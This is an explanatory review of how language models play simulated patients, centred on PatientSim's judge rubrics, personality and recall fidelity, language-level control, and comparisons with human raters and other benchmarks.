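On rubrics held out from training, RubriX's most probable score was correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge. But these rubrics came from the same sources as the training data, an overlap that also inflated Prometheus's results. The commercial judge Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets of human judgments. RubriX's advantage is speed. It can store a rubric's vectors and reuse them, and a judgment then takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. But it gives no written feedback, so a developer whose simulated patient gets a 2 for recall can't see why.

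Rubrics have changed more than the prompts around them, and many now consist of separate yes-or-no items instead of one scale. LexRubric's judge checks each item independently, and software then computes the overall score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) adds pairwise ranking, so the judge passes or fails both responses on each criterion and also picks the better one. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives a practical reason for yes-or-no items. When the developers tried to divide some criteria into five levels, even human experts found it hard to score responses accurately.

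Models increasingly write the rubrics too. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) bans vague words such as "good" and requires criteria with a clear boundary between pass and fail. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that explicit rubrics are also useful because people can read and edit them, whereas the criteria of a judge trained to have good taste are hidden in its parameters.

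The rubrics in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* are the closest to persona scoring, because they measure how strongly a model's replies show a particular behaviour. The judge chooses between a strong match (1.0), a partial match (0.5), a weak or ambiguous match (0.2) and no match (0). Each rubric lists decision rules in order, and the judge assigns the label from the first rule that applies. The rubric also includes an example for every label and an instruction to score what a reply does rather than its surface wording. This instruction would be useful for scoring a model that plays a forgetful patient, since the model can easily add "I don't remember" to an otherwise complete answer.

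Researchers have not settled which scoring scale is best. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) describes earlier findings on scales as mixed and notes that few studies compare several design choices.

### What PatientSim changed

PatientSim keeps the order of the Prometheus prompt and much of its wording, but changes most of what goes into it.

| | Prometheus | PatientSim |
|---|---|---|
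| Judge | Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned for grading | Gemini 2.5 Flash, not fine-tuned for the task |
| Text to grade | One response to an instruction | A whole conversation |
| Basis for grading | Rubric and reference answer | Rubric and persona |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Output | Feedback, then score | Feedback, then score |

The judge, Gemini, scores one criterion at a time. For recall, the criterion is whether the patient's ability to remember medical and personal information is consistent with the assigned level. Like Prometheus, Gemini must follow the rubric strictly and ignore its general impression of quality. The four-point scale has no midpoint, so the judge can't choose a neutral score when it is unsure.

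Leaving out the reference answer makes sense because the doctor's next question depends on what the patient has just said, so no single reference conversation would fit every exchange. The persona partly replaces it, but describes the behaviour without showing what a perfect performance sounds like. It is unclear how much this matters for Gemini. When Kim, Suk and colleagues removed the reference answers from FLASK, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.411 for the larger Prometheus 2 model, but only from 0.679 to 0.616 for GPT-4. A strong general-purpose judge may therefore depend less on a reference answer.

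Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 provides no evidence about PatientSim's scores, because it comes from a different model that graded single responses on a different scale and used reference answers. PatientSim's judge needs its own comparison with human raters, which Kyung and colleagues made with their four doctors.

### Scoring a forgetful patient

An excerpt from Kyung and colleagues shows how much a rubric's wording can matter. A human doctor asks a patient with low recall, a neutral personality and intermediate English about chronic conditions, giving diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease as examples. The patient reports high blood pressure and "something with my thyroid", mentions taking medicine for it, and adds, "That's all I remember." When the doctor asks about family, the patient thinks the mother had skin problems and the father had "something with his heart", but doesn't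 remember exactly.

PatientSim's published template has slots for the four score descriptions but doesn't include their wording. Both rubrics below, and the feedback and scores that follow, are therefore illustrative.

| Score | Detailed rubric (illustrative) | Vague rubric (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recalls all history precisely, including names and dates | Recall does not fit the assigned level |
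| 2 | Expresses doubt but still gives nearly all the details | Recall fits the assigned level poorly |
| 3 | Forgets names or details but still reports the main conditions | Recall mostly fits the assigned level |
| 4 | Repeatedly forgets major history, such as diagnoses, operations or current medication | Recall fits the assigned level well |

With the detailed rubric, a judge might write, "The patient cannot name the thyroid condition or its medicine and is vague about both parents, but reports two chronic conditions and does not clearly forget a major one. Score: 3."

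With the vague rubric, the same judge might write: "The patient is unsure about several questions and twice mentions not remembering. This fits a low recall level. Score: 4."

Both scores are reasonable under their rubrics. The vague rubric leaves the judge to decide what low recall looks like, and the most obvious sign is a patient who talks about forgetting, so it would favour models that say they have a bad memory over models that leave out details. An extra point in every third conversation would almost close the 0.37-point gap between PatientSim's best and worst models.

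*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that removing the descriptions of the middle scores on a five-point scale had little effect on agreement with human raters. For PatientSim, the description of a 4 probably matters most, because its models score so high that they differ mostly between 3 and 4. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that other details of the prompt, including the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores, can also change the scores a judge gives.

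Even with a detailed rubric, a judge can't reliably score a patient's recall without the medical record. PatientSim's scoring template has a slot for the persona but no separate one for the record. If the record lists a bowel operation that the patient in the excerpt never mentioned, the patient has forgotten something major and deserves a 4. If it lists only high blood pressure and a thyroid condition, the patient has remembered every diagnosis, and even a 3 seems too high. A judge that sees only the conversation and the persona can't tell these cases apart. Patients with good recall are supposed to give details that match their documented history, but without the record, the judge can check only whether they sound confident.

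## Whether assigned personality shows in what the model says and does

Personality seems easier to check than a patient's recall, which a judge needs the medical record to score. Self-report, the persona's own answers to a Big Five questionnaire, takes little effort to collect and doesn't require a judge model or a conversation.

### What questionnaires can show

Early research relied heavily on self-report. Serapio-García and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2025) gave models standard Big Five questionnaires. Large, instruction-tuned models answered consistently, and prompts could shift their scores. In *PersonaLLM* (2024), Jiang and colleagues also had their personas write stories. Human readers could recognise traits in the writing, though less accurately when they knew an AI had written it. *InCharacter* (2024) interviewed characters instead of giving them a questionnaire,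 which comes closer to observing behaviour.

High trait scores are easier to produce than low ones. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova gave six small or inexpensive models a one-line prompt, such as "You have low agreeableness", and a questionnaire with ten statements per trait, 100 times for each setting. When the prompt assigned a high trait, 29 of the 30 averages were above 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it assigned a low trait, for which a perfect score is 1, GPT-4o mini's averages were between 1.00 and 2.00, but Claude 3 Haiku averaged 3.39 for agreeableness, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 3.

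Four of the six models usually did not agree with the statement "Insult people", although a very disagreeable person presumably would. GPT-4o mini agreed with it in 99 of 100 runs. But when it played patients in PatientSim, the judge gave it only 2.76 out of 4 for distrustful patients and the same score for impatient ones. Apparently, a model can more easily claim to be unpleasant on a questionnaire than act unpleasantly towards a doctor.

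*The Personality Illusion* compared self-report with behaviour in twelve instruction-tuned models, using tasks from psychology. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion and can change its answer. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy (0.03). Without such a prompt, self-reported traits predicted behaviour little better. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

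Big Five questions may be too general to predict what a model does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. They therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game. When 11 models answered the task questions and did the task in the same conversation, their answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as strongly as in people. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

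In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply, which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier answers when these were in the same conversation. Persona prompts made self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make behaviour match them. For a simulated patient, asking whether she intends to question the doctor's advice would probably predict her behaviour better than asking how trusting she is. But if she answers in the same conversation, her answer becomes part of the prompt and may cause the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

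Rewriting the questionnaire doesn't seem to make self-reports a reliable guide to behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and found that 25 models' answers to the statements were a poor guide to their choices in the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new statements about language model behaviours, such as refusing too often. For responsiveness, one of the traits measured, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with a judge model's ratings of behaviour but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. Both papers examine models' own tendencies instead of assigned personas, so they are only indirect evidence about role-play.

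### PatientSim's scores by personality

PatientSim's scores are better evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire because its judge reads whole conversations. The table gives each personality's average score out of 4. The fractions in the scores imply that most averages come from about 17 conversations.

| Model | Neutral | Overanxious | Overly positive | Verbose | Impatient | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
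| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.76 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.41 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.82 | 3.18 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
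| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.00 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The neutral patients' perfect scores are weak evidence of role-play, because Kyung and colleagues define neutral as straightforward communication, which is close to how these models talk anyway. The overanxious scores are stronger evidence, because assistants don't normally say anxious things such as asking whether they are dying. But those scores are all 3.88 or higher, so they don't show which model plays an anxious patient best.

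Almost all the differences between models come from the impatient and distrustful patients, which is hidden when scores are averaged over personalities. Qwen2.5 72B has an overall personality score of 3.30, but its distrustful patients average 1.71, so most of them must have scored 1 or 2.

Model size explains little of the difference. The two Qwen models did about equally badly, although one is ten times larger. Llama 3.1 70B did somewhat better than the 8B version, but the Llama family improved most between versions 3.1 and 3.3 at the same size, where the distrustful score rose from 2.71 to 4.00. Training changes between the two versions seem to have mattered more than the number of parameters.

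### What personality does to the diagnosis

The diagnoses provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of the acting. With Llama 3.3 as the patient, the model doctor's five most likely diagnoses included the right one for 94% of overanxious patients (16 of 17), 71% of neutral ones and 38% of overly positive ones (6 of 16). The groups are small, but the gap between overanxious and overly positive patients is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

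Kyung and colleagues attribute the low figure to patients who play down their symptoms, which leads the doctor to suspect something less serious. In one example, an overly positive patient describes "some belly discomfort", says it may come from food and adds that it is a bit better now. Jang and colleagues' DischargeBench includes a similar patient, a "minimizer" who insists on being fine. The anxious patient has the opposite effect, probably because she volunteers every symptom she has.

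The four human doctors saw the same patients and did better than the model doctor. Although they could name only three candidate diagnoses, they found the right one for 69% of the overly positive patients and 88% of the overanxious ones. They asked shorter questions and more of them, averaging about 20 turns with an overly positive patient, compared with the model doctor's 14. Their success also makes it less likely that the overly positive group contained the hardest cases by chance.

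The personality in the prompt therefore changed what information the patient gave as well as the tone, at least for Llama 3.3. This alone doesn't show fidelity, since a patient who left out symptoms at random would also be hard to diagnose. The smaller effects are less certain. The model doctor correctly diagnosed 59% of both the impatient and the verbose patients, but each group had only 17 patients, so these results are compatible with no difference from neutral patients.

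### The same personality in another role or style

PatientSim's personas are always patients talking to a doctor. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play the same personalities in different situations. Each prompt combined a role (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer), an expressive style (emotional, rational or unspecified) and a personality. The personality was either unspecified or high in one Big Five trait, described with adjectives such as "tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying". Twenty dialogues per combination made 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all five traits in every dialogue from 1 to 5.

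Nagao and colleagues measured the influence of each factor with ω², an estimate of the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains:

ω² = (SS_factor − df_factor × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS_total is the total variation in the scores (the sum of squared deviations from the mean), and SS_factor is the part associated with the factor. MS_error is the variance among dialogues with identical prompts, and df_factor is the factor's number of settings minus one. The subtraction removes the variation that a factor would appear to explain by chance. The table gives the results for English, without interactions between factors.

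| Trait that the judge rated | Personality in the prompt | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

An instruction to sound rational or emotional affected the conscientiousness score far more than an instruction to be organised, reliable and thorough. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 already sounds conscientious and agreeable, so adjectives can't raise the score much. Nagao and colleagues tested only high levels of each trait, and a prompt for low agreeableness might have had a much larger effect.

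Role also mattered, since all the personalities except the neurotic one looked fairly similar as salespeople. Even with no trait in the prompt, an emotional style made the speaker seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. A judge who finds our patient neurotic may therefore be responding partly to emotional language.

Prompts still control neuroticism better than any other trait, which fits PatientSim's high scores for overanxious patients. But the control may be crude. In the chat role, every neurotic persona received the maximum score, even when instructed to sound rational, so this test can't show whether GPT-5.2 could play someone who is only slightly anxious.

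Results were broadly similar in English and Japanese, with average scores typically differing by 0.30 to 0.50 points. For comparison, Nagao and colleagues had a second judge model, o3-mini, rate the English dialogues. For four of the five traits, changing the language shifted scores about as much as changing the judge, or less. Neuroticism scores differed more between languages (0.50 points) than between judges (0.28). For example, a neurotic salesperson with a rational style seemed calmer in Japanese. No human rated any of the dialogues, so the results show how a judge model rates personality, as Nagao and colleagues acknowledge.

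### From questionnaires to conversation

A persona can also look different depending on the task. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political views. Each persona filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and had short conversations. GPT-4o labelled everything except the questionnaires, which have their own scoring keys. Consistency was measured by normalised entropy:

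H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. If the judge finds a persona disagreeable in six replies and agreeable in two, H is 0.81.

For personas with an assigned personality, the average entropy of personality labels (lower is more consistent) ranged from 0.25 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B. Labels were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts. In both kinds of chat, traits in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than traits it didn't mention.

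This result is less bad than it sounds, because the chat questions covered topics such as music and free time, and a disagreeable person can name a favourite band without being disagreeable. Responses counted towards inconsistency when GPT-4o was unsure which label applied, so a persona could lose points because a question gave it no opportunity to show its trait. A follow-up question helped slightly. A medical consultation gives a distrustful patient many more opportunities to show distrust, and PatientSim's prompt also specifies how to do so. The chat result is therefore a better guide to companions and game characters, which spend much of their time on small talk, than to simulated patients.

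Entropy also measures consistency rather than fidelity, so a persona that is always friendly despite its instructions would get a perfect 0. Reusens and colleagues also checked which traits the personas showed, and found that models had particular trouble staying antagonistic or unconscientious. Without instructions, the models tended to be happy, agreeable and conscientious. They also added stereotypical traits to personas. Sad personas, for example, came across as more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and a model playing an anxious patient may add traits in a similar way.

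### Can people recognise the personality?

PatientSim's judge and doctors knew which personality to look for, but the counsellors in *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) did not. Ten professionals and eight students practised with a simulated patient who misused alcohol. GPT-4o wrote the patient's replies, and an animated character spoke them. After three ten-minute sessions, 94% of the counsellors identified the patient's gender and 72% picked the right occupation from a list of five. Their answers for age, ethnicity and personality (a Myers-Briggs type) did not match the persona significantly more often than chance.

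The result for gender is weak evidence about the language model, because the counsellors could see the character and hear its voice. Personality is a harder test than occupation because it has to come through in behaviour, whereas a patient can simply mention their occupation. This version of the personality test was especially hard. If the counsellors chose from all sixteen types, a non-significant result means that at most three of the 18 were right, when chance alone would give about one. They might have done much better at telling an anxious patient from a distrustful one.

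Dollis, Brito and colleagues (2025) studied simpler traits in *When Avatars Have Personality*. Four physicians talked in Portuguese to two patients in virtual reality and rated their personalities. All four gave the calm patient 5 out of 5 for calmness, but their anxiety ratings for the anxious patient ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 3. Dollis and colleagues suggest that physicians may differ in how much anxiety they consider noteworthy. The anxiety ratings contrast sharply with PatientSim's near-perfect scores, though four raters are too few to support a firm conclusion.

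### Can models play unpleasant people?

Several of these results suggest that models can't play unpleasant people. Most models that answered Kao and Volkova's questionnaire avoided saying they insult people, and models had difficulty keeping up antagonistic personas across tasks. Several counsellors wanted the patient to resist more, and one asked for "some really hardcore resistance".

Dollis and colleagues also ran 500 consultations in which the doctor's lines were fixed. A judge rated how well each reply fitted the assigned personality and, as a control, a randomly chosen wrong one. Extroverted, anxious patients scored 4.65 out of 5 for the right personality and 2.21 for the wrong one. Introverted, irritable patients scored 3.04 and 3.08, so the judge couldn't distinguish their assigned personality from a wrong one. Introverted, distrustful patients scored 1.92 and 3.18, so the wrong personality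 fitted them better on average than the assigned one.

Some language models can play unpleasant people, although others mostly can't. In PatientSim, three models averaged 4.00 for distrustful patients, and Llama 3.3 also did so for impatient ones. That average requires the maximum score in every conversation. Some of the human doctors' comments even suggest that the simulated patients could be too unpleasant. One doctor was reminded of a real patient from the day before and found the simulation upsetting. Another complaint was that some simulated patients were so irritable that real ones would probably have walked out.

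Test design probably explains part of the disagreement. Dollis and colleagues think that distrust and irritation are hard to convey in very short replies. Their scripted doctor also couldn't react to the patient, and a single reply may offer no occasion for distrust. PatientSim's judge sees the whole conversation, in which a patient has many chances to object to a question. Test design doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama models differ so much with the same prompt. Kyung and colleagues suspect training for safety and helpfulness, but all eight models have had some training of that kind, so the details of that training must matter.

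Newer models differ just as much. *MedDialBench* (2026) needed a model to play a patient who hides symptoms and contradicts earlier statements, so it tested four leading models on two cases with nine scripted behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 produced all nine. GPT-5.1 produced two, although no content filter had blocked it. It withheld some information but otherwise acted like a slightly reserved, cooperative patient. Among four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the best two produced a little over half of what the script required in an easier version of the test. This pilot is small and tests deception more than hostility, but it shows that a recent, capable model can still play a difficult patient as a cooperative one.

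Two physicians checked 32 dialogues from *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) and found that its simulator kept to challenging personas instead of becoming cooperative. But those patients were forgetful or disoriented, and a model can play them without being rude, which other difficult patients may require.

Developers can also try to catch excessive politeness before the doctor sees it. The simulator in *ResidencyRL* (2026) drafts each reply and checks it for eleven kinds of failure, including being too cooperative. This check is useful because an overly cooperative model still plays a plausible, polite patient, with no refusal or error message to reveal the problem.

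## Whether models keep to a low or high language level

A model's knowledge makes it hard to play a patient with little English, because the model has to avoid words it would normally use, act as if it doesn't understand questions it could easily answer, and do without most of its medical knowledge. Its usual politeness is not an obstacle, since such a patient can be polite too. A model can manage one of these three tasks without the others, and the evidence is much better for speech than for understanding or knowledge.

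### How PatientSim sets the level

Kyung and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for each requirement, based on the official CEFR descriptions.

| | Basic (A) | Intermediate (B) | Advanced (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Simple words, short phrases, frequent grammar mistakes | Common words, connected sentences, occasional small mistakes | Full vocabulary, complex and precise sentences |
| Understanding | Only everyday words; often needs repetition | Main ideas of everyday conversation; needs help with technical or abstract language | Everything, including complex explanations |
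| Medical terms | Very simple ones, with limited medical knowledge | Common ones, but not specialised ones | Highly specialised ones, with expert-level knowledge |

Each prompt also contains sample words. The general words come from a public dictionary of about 10,000 English words, each labelled with a CEFR level. The dictionary lacks medical terms, so GPT-4o wrote 30 for each level in each of three rounds. Kyung and colleagues kept the terms that appeared in at least two rounds and removed any that appeared at more than one level. They drew ten words per level at random for each patient, so two patients with basic English know slightly different words. Basic and intermediate patients also get samples of words they don't understand.

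A doctor is unlikely to use any of those words, so the prompt adds a general rule that the patient can't understand anything harder than the examples at her level. The model has to judge the difficulty of every new word from a few examples. It also has to decide whether the patient would understand a question that the model itself understands.

In one published excerpt, a human doctor asks a patient with basic English about medication. The patient reports taking "many pills" and names aspirin and buspirone, an anxiety drug. The doctor then asks about "ibd or ibs", and the patient doesn't understand. Knowing the word "buspirone" need not be a mistake, since people learn the names of their own pills and this patient has good recall. The failure to understand is also weak evidence of basic English, because many fluent speakers don't know what IBD is either. (The doctor's explanation, "inflammatory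 bowel disease", is not much easier.)

### Scores by level

The table gives the average language score, out of 4, that the judge model assigned. The fractions in the scores imply that each model played 35 basic, 34 intermediate and 31 advanced patients.

| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.46 | 3.74 | 3.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.43 | 3.65 | 4.00 |
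| GPT-4o mini | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 3.34 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.31 | 3.15 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.29 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.26 | 3.38 | 3.94 |

No model scored as low on language level as several did with distrustful patients, where averages fell as low as 1.71. Seven of the eight models did best with advanced English, which is close to their usual output. The exception, the small Qwen model, did worst with advanced English but had the highest intermediate score of all the models.

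The eight models played basic and intermediate English about equally well, with average scores of 3.39 and 3.44. Llama 3.3 scored 0.16 points higher for patients with basic English, but a difference that small could be chance. Basic English has obvious signs that a model can produce, such as missing verbs and "What?". An intermediate speaker makes only occasional small mistakes and understands most questions, so it is harder to tell whether a model is playing the role well or has briefly stopped playing it.

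Llama 3.3, which had the best average persona score, came seventh out of eight for language, scoring 3.40 across all levels. Qwen2.5 72B, which mostly failed to play distrustful patients, came first with 3.68. A developer who needs patients with limited English can't choose a model by its overall score.

The scores call for some caution, partly because the judge and the doctors agreed less closely on language than on personality or recall. A bigger problem is that the criterion covers whether the patient's "vocabulary, grammar, fluency" fit the assigned level but does not mention understanding. A model could therefore answer every difficult question in broken English and still merit a 4.

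### Sentence length

Kyung and colleagues also measured how long the sentences were when Llama 3.3 played the patients, which requires no judge.

| Level | Words per sentence with the model doctor | Words per sentence with human doctors | Turns with the model doctor | Turns with human doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.0 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 21.4 |
| Intermediate | 11.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Advanced | 27.0 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 15.8 |

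The model clearly distinguishes the language levels. When playing patients with basic English, it keeps to short phrases whoever is asking. With advanced patients, it seems to ignore the instructions to limit sentences to 20 words and to show good English through precise vocabulary instead of longer replies.

The average of 27.0 is a little misleading, though, because it includes verbose patients. The other five personalities averaged between 8.6 and 14.0 words per sentence across all language levels, so their advanced speakers can't have used many very long sentences. Patients who were both advanced and verbose probably caused much of the excess. With human doctors, the verbose patients' average fell by half, to 13.8 words, and the advanced average also fell below the limit.

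Language level had little effect on diagnosis. The model doctor's list of five included the right diagnosis for 66% of patients with basic English, 67% with intermediate English and 61% with advanced English. Human doctors were right for 74%, 83% and 71%. With about 35 patients per level, these differences could easily be due to chance. Limited English made consultations longer but, unlike an overly positive personality, did not seem to leave the doctor with much less information.

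This may be because the patient is instructed to keep asking until a question is simple enough, so a doctor who keeps rephrasing should eventually get the information. A model that understood more than it was supposed to would also produce this result. The model doctor was instructed to match the patient's level, but it did not simplify its language much for basic patients. Its sentences averaged 12.2 words with them and 14.8 with advanced patients.

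### Measures that need no judge

Sentence length is also one of the two ingredients of the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability formula from 1975 that estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The patient who takes many pills replies with five words, including both drug names, in three sentences with ten syllables in total. The grade is 0.39 × 1.67 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 8.7. In another excerpt, an advanced patient says, "My Foley catheter was last changed about a week ago, during my routine visit." This sentence has 14 words and 22 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 1.57 − 15.59 = 8.4.

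According to the formula, the patient who speaks in fragments uses slightly harder English. Without the two drug names, that patient's reply would have a grade of only 0.7. The formula is meant for longer passages, where a few long words matter less, but drug names come up throughout a medical conversation.

Over a whole conversation, sentence length would matter more. The 23-word difference in sentence length between basic and advanced patients accounts for about nine grades, even if both groups use the same words. The formula would therefore separate PatientSim's levels very well without showing whether the model had changed its vocabulary.

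Vocabulary counts fill that gap by looking up each of the patient's words in a dictionary like the one Kyung and colleagues used and calculating what share is above her level. They detect when a basic-level patient says "nevertheless", but they don't measure grammar, and they miss difficult expressions made of easy words, such as "put up with". Medical words would need their own list so that the patient doesn't lose points for naming her illness.

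A CEFR classifier is a model trained on texts that people have assigned to levels, so it can assess grammar and vocabulary together. Its ratings depend on the kind of text it was trained on, because text written for beginners is simple but correct, while beginners' own writing is full of mistakes. A classifier trained on textbooks may not rate a convincing imitation of a beginner as beginner-level, and one trained on learners' essays may rate text as beginner-level just because it has a few wrong verb endings.

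All of these measures cover only what the patient says, so they can't show what she understood. A direct test would be to ask her the same question in two wordings, such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", and count how often she answers only the easier one. PatientSim has no such test, although its prompt specifies this behaviour.

### Why doctors disliked some basic patients

Four of the roughly 35 patients with basic English disappointed the human doctors, and only one other patient did. The doctors said these four gave limited and inadequate answers. The reasons they chose most often were "unnatural tone (overly formal or rigid)" and "inconsistent behavior within the interaction".

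Kyung and colleagues think the doctors mistook traits of the persona for faults in the role-play. In their view, a small vocabulary came across as an unnatural tone. Three of the four patients also had poor recall, and partial memory lapses may have looked like inconsistency. This is plausible, since a patient with few words and a bad memory can't tell a doctor much, however well the model plays her. The doctors also had to pick their reasons from a list, in which only "other" covered a patient who says too little.

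But the complaint about tone could also be correct. People with little English don't normally sound formal. They point to where it hurts, mix in words from their own language or ask a relative to help. PatientSim's patients communicate only by text, and their prompt bans descriptions of gestures. A simulated patient limited to four-word sentences may follow its description closely without resembling many real patients.

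### Education and health literacy as separate settings

*From Discharge Notes to Patient Understanding* (Jang, Yao and Yu, 2026) presents DischargeBench, in which all patients speak fluent English and only their education and health literacy affect how they talk and what they understand.

A patient with elementary education says "my chest feels heavy" instead of "chest tightness" and struggles with words like "hypertension". One who finished high school follows "twice daily" but may miss "with food". A college-educated patient understands detailed explanations but may skim over what she assumes she knows. A patient with low health literacy can't reliably interpret a prescription label, even one with common words, and gets dosing intervals wrong. One with high health literacy notices conflicts in her discharge plan, such as two drugs with overlapping side effects.

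PatientSim's basic patient says that she doesn't understand, which helps the doctor. In DischargeBench, a patient with elementary education or low health literacy may instead nod along to hide her confusion. This is probably more realistic, but it is much harder to score, because a patient who nods without understanding sounds the same as one who has understood. The education and health literacy settings also overlap, since both descriptions include nodding along.

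Two emergency physicians tested the simulator, which also uses Llama 3.3 70B, on 48 patients and rated it for five criteria on a four-point scale.

| Criterion | What the physicians rated |
|---|---|
| Personality | Whether the patient conveys the intended persona |
| Education level | Whether her language reflects her education |
| Health literacy | Whether her language reflects her health literacy |
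| Recall level | Whether her memory fits the assigned level |
| Medical coherence | Whether she fits the medical scenario |

The physicians agreed or strongly agreed in at least 92% of ratings on every criterion, and they never strongly disagreed. They disagreed most often on personality, in 8% of ratings, so education and health literacy scored about as well or better. Jang and colleagues conclude that portraying the persona is the simulator's hardest task.

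The ratings of how the patients talk are encouraging. But even the health literacy question is about the patient's use of language, so a model could score well just by sounding uninformed. Both physicians practise in South Korea and may be less familiar with how Americans of different educational backgrounds speak. The good ratings also may not be due to the prompt alone, because a second model checks each of the patient's replies in the benchmark's conversations. It can add a correction to the patient's prompt or, after a severe failure, have the reply rewritten.

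The benchmark's results roughly indicate whether the patients struggle with difficult language. The comprehension score is the share of questions about the discharge plan that the patient answers correctly, with half credit for partly correct answers. The topic score measures how much of the required material the tested model, called the educator, covered.

| Educator | Grade level of its language | Topic score | Patient's comprehension |
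|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6 | 0.708 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.4 | 0.663 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6 | 0.658 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.5 | 0.627 | 0.450 |

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-32B covered almost the same amount of material. Qwen's language was nearly four grade levels easier, yet its simulated patients understood less. If the patients with little education struggled with hard language as real ones do, one might expect Qwen's patients to understand more. The results give no sign that simpler language helped, although GPT-5.4 mini may have explained things better or more accurately, and the averages include well-educated patients.

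The test's design may be part of the reason. The model still has the whole conversation in its context when it answers the questions, so it can look up a medication that a confused patient would have missed. Each question comes with instructions to answer only from the conversation and to say "I don't know" if a topic did not come up, but with no reminder that the patient may have misunderstood.

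### Comparison with real readers

Unlike the work above, *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a simulated patient's understanding with that of real people. It uses discharge summaries, the written instructions that patients take home. The researchers collected 96 valid responses through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants. Each person read part of a summary and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Eight asked for information, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two asked how clear or difficult the text was.

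GPT-4 answered the same questions while role-playing people with different backgrounds. Each persona was a short phrase, such as "someone who has never received a college degree". Unlike PatientSim's prompt, this phrase leaves the model to infer what such a person would understand, so it better tests what models do without detailed instructions.

| Persona | Information questions | Perception questions |
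|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 88% | 75% |
| Lower education | 72% | 75% |
| Average over all personas | 58% | 52% |
| Random guessing | 28% | 27% |

GPT-4 simulated education better than any other attribute. Its answers matched those of the corresponding group 77.5% of the time on average, compared with 40.6% for how often someone visits an emergency room. Weighted by the number of questions, the match rate was 85.4% for higher education and 72.6% for lower education.

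Ma and colleagues suggest that educated people answer more alike, which makes them easier to predict. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since each of the four summaries had eight information questions, and 88% and 72% correspond to 28 and 23 matches out of 32. Even in the less educated group, most people had finished high school and some had attended college.

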